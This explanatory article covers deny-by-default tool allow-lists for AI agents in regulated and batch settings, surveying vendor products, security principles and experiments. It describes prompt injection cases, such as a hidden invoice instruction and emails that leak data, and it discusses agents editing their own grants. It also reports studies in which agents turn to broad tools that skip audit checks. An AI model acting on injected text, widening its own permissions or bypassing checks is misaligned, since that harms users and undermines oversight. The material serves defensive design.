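# Deny-by-default tool allow-lists for AI agents in regulated settings, and why they stall batch jobs

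## What is a deny-by-default tool allow-list, and how does it decide each call?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and issuing calls to outside functions, known as tools. A tool might query a database, send an email, restart a server or pay an invoice. Without tools, the model can only produce text. Under a deny-by-default tool allow-list, the agent starts with no tools, someone grants it particular ones, and software outside the model refuses every call that no grant covers. This control appeals to organizations that hold health data, move money or run production systems, where one wrong call can do serious harm. It is harder to use for batch jobs, which process many items, usually on a schedule, with nobody present to answer questions.

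An insurer might use an agent to settle claims for broken windshields, such as claim 4417. The model has no direct access to the claims database. It receives a set of tool descriptions, each with a name, a purpose and the arguments the tool expects, and responds with a structured request to call `get_claim` with the argument 4417. The host program around the model runs the query and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Based on that result, the model might request a payment and then a letter to the customer.

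Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They define a tool invocation as any request coming through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information, so looking at a claim counts as well as paying it. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. With so many tools available, it is harder for operators to decide which to leave out than to find ones to connect.

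A grant is a recorded permission for a named agent to call a named tool, sometimes only with certain arguments or until a certain date. An agent's allow-list is the full set of its current grants. Under deny-by-default, the system refuses any call that matches no grant. An ask rule holds a call until a person or another reviewer decides on it. Most products also have explicit deny rules, because people write broad grants and then need to block some of the calls those grants allow.

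### Two principles from 1975

The idea is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers, two of which apply directly to tool lists. The principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A user starts with no access, and the system identifies the conditions that justify granting it. They favor this approach because a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which ordinary use may never reveal.

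Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. A deny-by-default allow-list can fail to meet this standard, because it starts empty but doesn't limit how many tools the operator adds. For example, an agent that started with no tools and was then granted forty, of which it uses three, is still deny-by-default but holds far more permissions than least privilege allows.

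The same paper's glossary includes a precursor to the ask rule, the "prescript", which it defines as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. Its purpose is to create an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles serve best as warnings rather than absolute rules, and that a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

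Official guidance has since included the approach of starting with an empty list. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalog that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-53, contains a control, CM-7(5), titled "allow-by-exception". An organization that adopts it identifies the software programs authorized to run on a system, applies a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy", and reviews the list at an interval it chooses. The preceding control, CM-7(4), lists forbidden programs and permits all others. The catalog includes both controls, so citing SP 800-53 does not by itself settle which approach a system should take.

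Nor does CM-7(5) mention agents. Its text concerns programs, though NIST adds that the same concept may apply to user actions, and that a listing may cover only specific versions of a program. Extending it to an agent's tool calls is a reasonable reading, but it remains a reading. NIST does have work under way on adapting the catalog to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among its proposed use cases. (The title follows an executive order of September 2026, under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence".)

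### One call, step by step

Suppose the insurer writes five rules for its claims agent.

| Rule | Tool | Applies when | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_claim` | always | Allow |
| 2 | `get_policy` | always | Allow |
| 3 | `pay_claim` | the amount is $500 or less | Allow |
| 4 | `pay_claim` | the amount is over $500 | Ask |
| 5 | `pay_claim` | the receiving account is abroad | Deny |

The system looks at deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and refuses anything that matches none of them.

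The model processes claim 4417 and outputs a proposed call to pay $320 to a domestic account. Before running the call, the host program passes it to a separate piece of software, which Surapani and colleagues, following standard usage, call a policy enforcement point. That software compares the tool's name, the arguments and the caller's identity with the rules. The call matches no deny or ask rule, but rule 3 allows it, so the payment goes out.

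A second claim comes to $1,200. Rule 4 matches, so the system notifies a claims handler and holds the call until the handler decides. If the handler approves, the payment goes through.

The agent then calls `send_letter` to write to the first customer. The system refuses the call because the list has no rule for letters, and it cannot distinguish a missing rule from a deliberate prohibition. This is a false refusal, which means the refusal of a call that the task needed and that the task's owner, here the insurer, would have approved.

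AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar check in a real product. The Amazon cloud service intercepts each call passing through a gateway, the common entry point for an agent's tools, and evaluates it outside the agent's own code. Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". Cedar takes the user's name from the sign-in token, so a model can't pass the check by writing "I am John". The amount comes from the tool's arguments, which the model supplies, so the check can confirm that $320 is under the limit but not that it is the right sum for claim 4417.

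The refund example also contains a false refusal. The stated requirement allows refunds of $500 or less, but the code permits only amounts less than 500. A refund of exactly $500 matches no permit, so Cedar denies it.

A rule's conditions can also depend on the time of day, a content-safety score, or earlier events in the same session, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes. Rules based on earlier events let an operator require approval before a transfer, stop an action after a set number of uses, or keep a running total under a budget. The insurer's table has no such rules, so its agent could make a hundred payments of $499 in an afternoon without triggering rule 4.

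### When two rules match

If the $320 goes to an account abroad, two rules match, one allowing the payment and one denying it. The insurer's system refuses the payment because it checks deny rules first. Nearly every product examined here gives explicit denials similar priority, but the products differ in how they rank allow and ask rules.

Cedar has only permit and forbid rules. It allows a call if a permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, and it denies every other call, including one that matches no rule. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for operating cloud infrastructure, also has ask rules, which require approval. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, it checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, so a call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule runs without approval. Microsoft intends this order to let users skip approval for a tool they have already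 validated. Any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation, but only an administrator can write deny and ask rules. Docker uses the same order for its agent.

*Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a proposal at the software-hosting company GitLab, takes the opposite approach and applies the most restrictive matching rule. A developer could allow every command of the package manager npm but set `npm publish`, which releases code, to "ask", and publishing would always prompt. Under Azure's order, with equivalent rules, the agent could publish the package without a prompt.

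Other systems rank rules by position or number. SecureAuth's *Access Policies* describes a commercial gateway for agents that checks rules from top to bottom and applies the first match. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, computes a priority for each rule and applies the matching rule with the highest priority, according to its documentation page *Policy engine*. Moving an unchanged rule file from one product to another can therefore change which calls are allowed.

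### When no rule matches

Deny-by-default means refusing any call that no rule allows, and products differ most in how they handle such calls. AWS states in its security guidance, *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, that its gateway alone is not deny-by-default, because any tool added to the gateway is available at once to every agent that reaches its address. To block calls by default, the operator has to attach a policy engine, which denies everything if it contains no policies. The operator also has to set the engine to enforce its decisions, since AWS offers a mode that only records them. That mode is useful for testing but easy to leave on.

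Azure SRE Agent's permission system is not an allow-list in the sense defined above, because it does not deny unmatched calls by default. When no access rule matches a call, the agent runs the tool unless the tool itself requires approval. In Review mode, tools that require approval wait for a person. In Autonomous mode, the system approves them automatically, along with calls that match an explicit ask rule. An administrator's script, which Microsoft calls a hook, takes precedence over all of this and can override even a global deny, though the system logs every override. An administrator could make the system strict by denying tools one pattern at a time.

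GitLab sorts tools into those that read, write and delete. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* documents a beta feature that gives owners three modes for each tool: always allow, always ask and always deny. By default, GitLab allows reading and prompts the user before writing or deleting. It also allows any tool that has no rule configured at any level, but if the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error, the agent receives no tools. This is still a large change from before, when, by GitLab's own account, an agent approved for a project could invoke any of its tools, including destructive ones.

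An allow-list can only decide calls that reach the check. Saltzer and Schroeder also made this a principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. The principle is hard to keep. In GitLab, for example, the configured modes have no effect on agent workflows that run unattended in CI/CD runners, the machines that carry out a project's automated build and release jobs, because the runner's own permissions apply instead. Other limits partly close this gap. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*, each workflow has tools specific to its purpose and, by default, can reach only the GitLab server over the network.

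Sessions on a developer's own machine had a different fault. GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform*, an issue-tracker entry, reports that administrators' rules had no effect on tool approvals there. The server looked up the rules meant for web sessions and also accepted whatever privileges the user's software sent. An auditor who read only the settings page would not have seen the problem. GitLab's *[FF] duo_workflow_local_tool_governance* describes a fix behind a switch that is off by default.

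### Hidden, refused and discouraged tools

GitLab's "always deny" removes the tool from the descriptions the model receives, so the model has no reason to include it in a plan. If a plan calls for the tool anyway, the agent gets an error citing the policy. Gemini CLI does the same, and its *Policy engine* documentation gives better security and less text for the model to process as the reasons for hiding the tool.

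Hiding works only on whole tools. The insurer cannot hide `pay_claim` just for foreign accounts, because the agent needs the tool's description to pay domestic ones. Gemini CLI therefore hides a tool only when the deny rule has no condition on the arguments. If a rule does depend on the arguments, the model has to see the tool and is refused when it makes a forbidden call. A refusal uses up a step, and the model can react to it. When a person rejects a call in GitLab, for instance, the agent may try another approach or stop.

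An instruction in the prompt is a much weaker control. The insurer could write "never pay accounts abroad" at the start of every session, and the model might follow it nearly always. But no software checks the call against that sentence, so if the model issues the payment anyway, it goes through. Airlock, a permission layer for agents, advises hiding tools because agents often try the ones they can see even when told not to, though this is a developer's observation, not a measurement. Prompt injection makes the weakness worse. In prompt injection, text in material the agent reads, such as a letter attached to a claim, gets the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. The model receives both the insurer's instructions and the letter's as text, but a rule outside the model applies whichever it follows.

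Anyone reviewing an agent's permissions can tell these cases apart by asking what would stop the call if the model made it now. Nothing would stop a call to a tool that is only discouraged.

### How empty the start really is

A product that denies by default can still start out allowing every call. In HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a walkthrough of the AWS engine, the first policy permits every signed-in user to invoke every tool, and the second forbids one of those tools. The engine refuses unmatched calls throughout, but the first policy leaves no call unmatched. SecureAuth's gateway also denies all requests when it has no rules, but each new organization starts with an "Allow all" rule so that agents work from the first day. Customers have to remember to delete that rule. ServiceNow, a business-software company,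 acknowledges in *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* that five new kinds of access rule, including those for AI agents, allowed access by default. It now denies access by default for these kinds on freshly reset installations.

Even configurations that look strict tend to let agents read without asking for approval. GitLab's defaults allow reads silently, Docker's sample settings approve every tool whose name begins with `read_`, and Microsoft suggests automatic approval for safe read-only tools. This is sensible for a programmer's assistant, because prompting at every opened file would make it useless and most of the damage it could do comes from writing. It works badly in a hospital or a bank, where opening the wrong person's record may itself be the breach. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorized release of information first among their categories of security violation, ahead of unauthorized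 changes.

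## Why is an empty tool set the safest start, and where does that argument fail?

An agent with no tools has the smallest set of possible effects. Adding a tool never shrinks that set, because the agent can ignore the new tool and make the same calls as before. Starting from none, the operator can add tools one at a time, so that each grant adds only effects that someone chose to allow.

R(T) can cover much more than the allow-list shows, because the list records permissions and R(T) depends on authority. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In their example, Bob may not read a password file, but he can learn its contents if Alice, who may read it, sends him copies. Karp put the distinction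 more plainly in a mailing-list exchange with Nicol and Miller (2026), saying that if a caller has permission to invoke a service and the service updates a database in response, the caller has the authority to make that update.

The inclusion itself is sound. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) relies on the same property, that an agent starting with more capabilities can never reach fewer, in a model where capabilities combine to unlock others. To draw a conclusion about safety from this, an operator needs four more premises, each of which can fail in ordinary use: every effect passes through the check, the agent cannot change its own grants, safety means the absence of harmful actions, and adding a tool never lowers the risk.

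### Effects that never reach the check

*AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defense against attacks spread over several operations, points out that the programs and remote services behind a tool can have effects that a check on the proposed call cannot detect. When the insurer's agent calls `get_policy`, for example, the vendor's server might copy the customer's name into a log that the vendor's staff can read. The insurer's check would record only a permitted lookup.

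The check can also happen at the wrong level. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents lack the layers at which an operating system can apply a policy, so rules at the tool call may leave gaps. For example, the tools of an agent that operates a web browser are clicks and keystrokes, and permission to click covers both opening a help page and confirming a bank transfer. The paper describes ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the browser's web requests instead, where the purpose of a click is easier to see.

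People act on the text an agent produces, even when the agent has no tools. Suppose a claims handler asks an agent with an empty allow-list to summarize a repair invoice that contains a hidden instruction to report that an inspector has confirmed the damage. The summary includes the false statement, and the handler pays. The allow-list had nothing to refuse because the agent made no tool call. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had no permission to pay but gained some authority over the payment through the handler. R(∅) is therefore the smallest set of effects, but not an empty one. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, which reports guidance from specialists at AWS and the security-training organization SANS Institute, also notes that prompt injection is a threat before an agent has any tools.

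### When the agent can change its grants

The insurer might keep its five rules in a file and later grant the agent a tool for editing files in the same folder. The list still has no entry for `send_letter`, but the agent can now add one. It could give itself access to other tools in the same way, possibly every tool connected to the host program.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the regress in 1975. Finding out whether a user could ever read a file requires checking whether the user has access now, then whether they can change the file's access list, then whether they can change who may change that list, and so on.

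An agent can also act through another agent's permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. A review that checks permissions one at a time may miss this. Parisel instead proposes mapping which agents can influence which others. Any two agents that can message each other are counted as influencing each other, because a reply can carry an injected instruction. The map is meant to help find risky configurations, and Parisel doesn't claim that every path on it gives one agent command over another.

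Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that under some rules for changing permissions, no procedure can always decide whether a program will ever acquire a given right. People often overstate this result. Miller and Shapiro stress that it applies to some sets of rules, not all, and that researchers have proved the question decidable for at least three protection systems. An operator can avoid the problem by making sure that no agent can change the allow-list, either directly or by approving a change. The agent's permissions then stay fixed until a person alters them.

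### Harm from doing nothing

A customer reports a burst pipe to an insurer's AI agent at 2 a.m. The agent reads the message but has no tool for sending a plumber, so the house floods until the office opens. The agent has taken no harmful action, but the customer is much worse off than if it could have sent one.

In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci traces this kind of failure to an unstated assumption in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle. Refusing by default is a safe way to fail only if the state after the refusal is safe. Massacci accepts that this state is safe in a system that provides information, because a user whose request fails can still use whatever she could use before. In a system that controls physical objects, however, a refusal may leave a dangerous process running.

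Massacci describes an attack in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta that flooded a heating system's internet connection. The heaters kept rebooting to restore contact until the heating shut down, and residents went through a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand. Massacci's second example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to take control back from the anti-stall software. Massacci likens the outcome to a refused request for administrator rights. The heaters lost a network connection and the administrator request is an analogy, so neither example is quite a case of an access list refusing a call. But both support the narrower point that software can be in a state its designers considered acceptable while the people who depend on it are in danger. Massacci adds that a US government catalog for control systems requires organizations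 to choose whether a component fails open or closed, but doesn't explain how to choose.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. An agent with no tools satisfies every safety property that concerns only its tool calls, but it cannot satisfy any liveness property that requires a tool call.

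Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, finds the same gap in a formal setting. Dongol compares an agent with a reference version that has the same plan and checks but a model that never obeys injected instructions. The agent is "relatively secure" if the reference version also has every leak the agent has. A system that denies every call trivially meets this standard, because neither version can leak through a call, so Dongol concludes that task completion needs a separate check. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, recall a joke about the same problem, the cryptographer Robert Morris's three rules for computer security: do not own a computer, do not power it on, and do not use one.

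### Worst-case harm and expected harm

Even if an empty tool set is the safest start, whether each added tool makes the agent riskier depends on how the operator measures risk.

Let h(e) be the harm of an outcome e, including the outcome where the agent does nothing. The worst-case harm W(T) is the largest h(e) that the agent can reach with tool set T. Adding tools to T to form a larger set T′ adds possible outcomes and removes none, so W(T) ≤ W(T′). This holds even for harm by omission, because an agent with a tool for sending a plumber can still leave it unused.

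Expected harm weights each outcome by how likely it is:

E(T) = Σ p_T(e) · h(e)

Here p_T(e) is the probability of outcome e when the agent has tool set T. Adding a tool changes these probabilities, which can lower expected harm.

In an invented example, the insurer's agent makes 10,000 payments of $320 in a month and sends 10 of them to the wrong account, which loses $3,200. With a `recall_payment` tool, the agent recovers 8 of the 10, leaving a loss of $640, but it also wrongly recalls 5 good payments, which cost $40 each to put right. The total loss falls to $840. The worst case is still $3.2 million, because the agent could misdirect every payment and recall none. That worst case would be higher if the tool could also recall payments from earlier months.

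A tool that alerts an engineer can lower expected harm in the same way, and so can a safer substitute for a tool the agent already has. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, which is software for running applications across many machines, recommends a "propose" version of every tool that acts. The agent proposes a change, and separate software applies it, keeping a history and a way to roll it back. Adding these versions makes the allow-list longer, but an agent that proposes most of its changes will probably do less damage than one that makes them directly.

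An undo mechanism that the agent can't access is better still. According to Help Net Security, the AWS and SANS guidance calls for backups that can't be altered, kept in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. These backups reduce h(e) itself for any outcome in which the agent destroys data, so they can lower both the worst-case and average harm without giving the agent new permissions.

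The weight to give the worst case depends largely on whether an outsider might steer the agent. Ordinary mistakes happen at some rate, so an average is a reasonable guide to the harm they do. An attacker who gets instructions into a claim letter will look for the most damaging effect in R(T), however rarely the agent would produce it by accident. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly point out that a model-based check that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

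Assuming the worst about every component can be too restrictive, however. Miller and Shapiro write that for 30 years, formal security research calculated the limits of authority from permissions alone, which amounts to treating every program as hostile. This is conservative, but it ignores programs written to enforce limits, and it led researchers to declare some workable policies impossible. For an agent, a sensible compromise is to treat the model as hostile but rely on ordinary tool code that engineers can inspect. If `pay_claim` can send money only to the account already on the policy, no request from the model can make it pay a stranger's account.

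### Grants that are too broad

Starting with an empty tool set does not limit how much access a single grant can add. A general shell, a tool that runs any command the agent gives it, takes up one line of an allow-list. It lets the agent read and delete files, install software and open network connections, within the permissions of the account it runs under. An allow-list with only a shell on it is shorter than the insurer's but allows far more, so it restricts very little. A database tool that accepts any query has the same problem on a smaller scale.

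Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference between broad and narrow access with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes only those to the program. On ordinary systems `cat` also runs with all of the user's access, but it doesn't need that access for this job. An agent tool that opens any file path the model supplies resembles `cp`, while one that receives only the documents for the current claim, already opened by the host program, resembles `cat`.

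A narrow tool can still do harm when the agent calls it with the wrong arguments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes per-tool allow-lists as "necessary but insufficient" and gives the example of `scale(deployment, 0)`. Scaling changes how many copies of an application are running and is routine, but scaling to zero takes the application offline. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes the permitted arguments in every grant, along with the operation type and the issuer's signature. Such limits shrink R(T), but a payment under the insurer's $500 limit can still be the wrong amount.

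Dongol works out how much a tool call's arguments matter when a person approves it. In one example, Alice approves each email reply before her agent sends it. If her approval covers any use of the sending tool, an injected instruction can use the tool to send private data from the agent's memory. That call also uses up the approval, so Alice's own reply is never sent. If she approves the exact reply, the injected call succeeds only when the private data is identical to that reply, and an attacker who reads the messages learns nothing extra. An attacker who can also time the messages learns whether the two match, because the reply then arrives one step early.

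Dongol checked these proofs by computer, but they cover only agents that fix a plan before reading any untrusted text. They don't cover the insurer's agent, whose model chooses each tool call as it runs.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

Suppose the insurer grants an agent one tool for reading medical reports, which injury claims require, and another for sending email. With both tools, the agent can email a customer's medical report to a stranger. With only one, it would lack either the report or a way to send it.

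In symbols, R({read, send}) is larger than R({read}) and R({send}) combined, which undermines the claim that each grant adds only effects someone chose to allow. One manager may have approved the reading tool and another the email tool, but neither approved using them together to leak data. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) notes that this doesn't require a particular attacker, since a sequence of individually authorized calls can exceed what any one policy was meant to permit.

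Spera proves more generally that any part of a safe set of capabilities is also safe, but that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. The smallest example has two capabilities and a forbidden result that requires both. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades. In Spera's analysis of multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that depended on several capabilities at once. Pricing a trip, for instance, requires both flight and hotel results. The figure measures how common combinations are in useful work, and is little evidence of how often they do harm.

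*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looks for dangerous combinations in ClawHub, a public collection of agent add-ons known as skills. One of the paper's rules flags anything that can both read files and send data over the network. Reviewing each skill separately would miss an agent that can do both only because one of its skills reads files and another sends data.

One response, recommended in the AWS and SANS guidance, is to ensure that no single agent combines access to sensitive data, communication with the outside and exposure to untrusted content. Another is to restrict which tool may follow which, as *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* does. The insurer could then block email once the agent has read a medical report. But these rules cover only pairs of tools, so to prevent a leak that needs three, the operator has to forbid a pair that may be harmless and useful without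 the third.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the restriction to the data instead. Each value carries limits on where it may go, and anything the agent makes from several values can go only where all of them could. A summary of a confidential report would inherit the report's limits. This method depends on good descriptions of the tools, and it works only for data movements that the system can observe.

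The operator can also take a tool away partway through a task. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up Alice's account number, then reads an email and summarizes it for her. If the agent can also fetch web pages, the email can contain an instruction to fetch an address that includes the account number, which reveals the number to whoever runs the site. To prevent this, the operator must withdraw the fetching tool by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, because the agent could make the injected call before any later withdrawal. The agent can still finish this task, since summarizing the email doesn't require a web page. But an agent that had to answer the email couldn't do so if the same rule withdrew its sending tool.

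### A tool that appears overnight

The argument is stronger against a deny-list, which permits every tool except those someone has named. When the vendor adds a tool to the server, the agent can call it unless someone adds it to the deny-list, whereas an allow-list permits the same tools as before. *Access Control and Authorization*, a Portland State University course page, describes an allow-list as failing closed and a deny-list as failing open when someone forgets an entry. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that people will give some objects in any large system too little thought, so it is safer to deny access to those by default.

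Suppose an outside vendor supplies the insurer's claims tools and updates its server overnight. The insurer has either a deny-list that names `delete_claim` or an allow-list that names `get_claim`.

| The vendor's change | Under the deny-list | Under the allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `export_customers` | The agent can call it | The system refuses it |
| Renames `delete_claim` to `remove_claim` | The agent can call it | The system refuses it |
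| Renames `get_claim` to `fetch_claim` | The agent can call it | The system refuses it |
| Changes what `get_claim` does but keeps its name | The agent can call it | The agent can call it |

The allow-list can prevent a leak or a deletion. But it also blocks a tool the agent needs if the vendor renames that tool. In a nightly job, this could affect every claim.

Neither list helps when a tool changes but keeps its name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* partly addresses this by recording a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each tool's description and argument format when someone approves the tool. If the vendor later alters the description, the hash no longer matches. A vendor could still change the code without changing the description, so the design also accepts tool servers only from an internal registry and verifies their signatures.

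Pattern rules weaken the allow-list's advantage. Docker's sample rule for names beginning with `read_` would admit a new `read_all_customers` tool as soon as it appeared, just as a deny-list would.

### Who notices the mistake

Saltzer and Schroeder also expected people to notice a mistaken refusal sooner than a mistaken permission, which affects how much harm each mistake does.

If the insurer forgets to grant `send_letter`, a handler working with the agent sees the refusal on the first claim and asks for the grant. If someone types $5,000 instead of $500 as the payment limit, the agent keeps paying claims without an error message, and the mistake may last until an audit. Even if both mistakes did equal harm per day, the excessive limit would do far more harm in total because it would last longer.

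This reasoning holds only if somebody is watching. In an overnight batch run, the refusal goes back to the model, which might skip the letter and continue with the next claim. Unless the system also alerts a person, a mistaken refusal can go unnoticed, much like a mistaken permission. The safer default then depends on how much harm each mistake does, and for a time-critical task the refusal may do more.

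A refusal also has to be noticed while there is still time to correct it. In Massacci's account of the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the denial came nine seconds after the pilots' request, and prompt detection didn't save the aircraft.

### What "maximal safety" can mean

An empty tool set allows an agent the fewest effects and gives the lowest worst-case harm if every tool call passes through the check, the agent cannot alter its own grants, and the material it reads and the people reading its output stay the same. It doesn't guarantee the lowest expected harm or ensure that the next tool grant will be safe. An agent without tools can still cause harm, since its text can mislead someone and its inaction can leave urgent work undone.

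The argument also applies only when one tool set contains the other. It cannot establish whether an agent that can only read medical reports is safer than one that can only send email, because neither agent's tool set contains the other's. To decide, the operator has to weigh the effects of each tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) criticizes methods that choose an agent's tools by relevance alone, because they treat a read-only search the same as an irreversible transfer of funds.

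In their guidance, AWS and SANS call default-deny at the tool call the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. The rule blocks calls that match no grant, but deciding which grants a task needs is harder. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue and then to summarize the same issue. Only the comment requires write access, and no one could have known the right permissions before the user made each request. A claims run that repeats the same steps every night is easier, because the operator can work out most of the list in advance.

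## What do experiments show about agents given fewer tools?

In most experiments, every request is different and a person or program has to work out which tools it needs, which is harder than choosing tools for a nightly claims run. Researchers usually measure how often attacks succeed or agents use permissions they don't need, and how many legitimate tasks the agents still finish. Both measures are necessary because a system that refused every call would block every attack but complete no task that needs a tool.

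### Removing whole tools

Much of this work uses AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. Its agents handle simulated banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work, while an attacker plants instructions in the data their tools return. One of the defenses in the original benchmark is a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools the agent will need, and the host program removes the rest. This gives each request its own small allow-list, which doesn't restrict the arguments the agent passes to those tools.

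In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared the filter with their own system and five other defenses. More legitimate tasks failed with the filter than with their system, and more attacks succeeded. They attribute both results to the filter's coarseness. If a user asks the agent to email Alice, the filter can either keep `send_email`, which an injected instruction can then use to write to anyone, or remove it, which makes the task impossible.

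### Writing a policy for each request

Progent restricts arguments as well as tools. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. A language model writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding three tools. Once the agent looks up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule covers `send_email`, so Progent refuses the call.

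In this design, injected text might persuade the model to loosen the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raised that objection to Progent in March 2026. The May 2026 version of Progent addresses it by using a logic solver to check whether the current policy already allows every call that the proposed policy would allow. If so, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval.

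Shi and colleagues ran both the agent and the policy writer on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without the defense and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark of injected instructions, the defense cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents finished about as many legitimate tasks as they did without the defense. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

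The approver in these runs accepted every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not the guarantee. For AgentDojo, the team also allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools in advance, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals, where reads need restricting too.

Other settings are closer to an unattended job. When Shi and colleagues froze the policy after its first draft, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. The agent finished fewer tasks than with updates on, though they still count its usefulness as maintained. Applying the narrowing updates and rejecting every expansion gave the lowest attack success rate of any automatic setting. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion.

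Of the proposed updates, 6% were expansions, which the researchers take as a sign that human approval would add little burden. But one task can produce several updates. If every task produced five, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of tasks would stop at least once to wait for a person.

AgenTRIM limits the tools an agent can see at each step, while MiniScope works with OAuth scopes, the permissions that online services attach to access tokens. Some scopes include others. Permission to edit a calendar, for example, usually includes permission to read it. MiniScope uses these relationships to look for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether this set is unique. For instance, a meeting's time might be available from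 either the calendar or the mailbox. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on the weights assigned to them.

### What agents choose when every tool works

Designers of these defenses tend to assume that problems come from outsiders. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that agents exceed the permissions a task needs only when hostile input prompts them to.

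*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents react when tools with modest permissions fail temporarily. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios gives an agent an ordinary task and six tools, three with modest permissions and three with broad ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the job alone. In one scenario, the task is to record an employee's new manager. A modest tool makes the change through the normal personnel system, with its notifications and audit log, while a broad one writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks. During the test, the modest tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection.

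Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which an agent used a broad tool before trying every narrower one it had, with no attacker involved. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. Errors caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one narrower tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

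The researchers suggest that safety training may make models more careful in fields such as healthcare. GPT-5.2's results fit that explanation, with a rate of 3.1% in healthcare and 14.3% in infrastructure. But DeepSeek-v3.2's healthcare rate was 33.8%, slightly above its average across all fields, so an operator can't count on a medical setting to make a model cautious.

General safety training did not fix the overuse of broad tools either. Training with AgentAlign cut one small model's score for harmful behavior from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its overuse of broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. On another model, overuse rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach it to use the narrowest sufficient tool for harmless ones.

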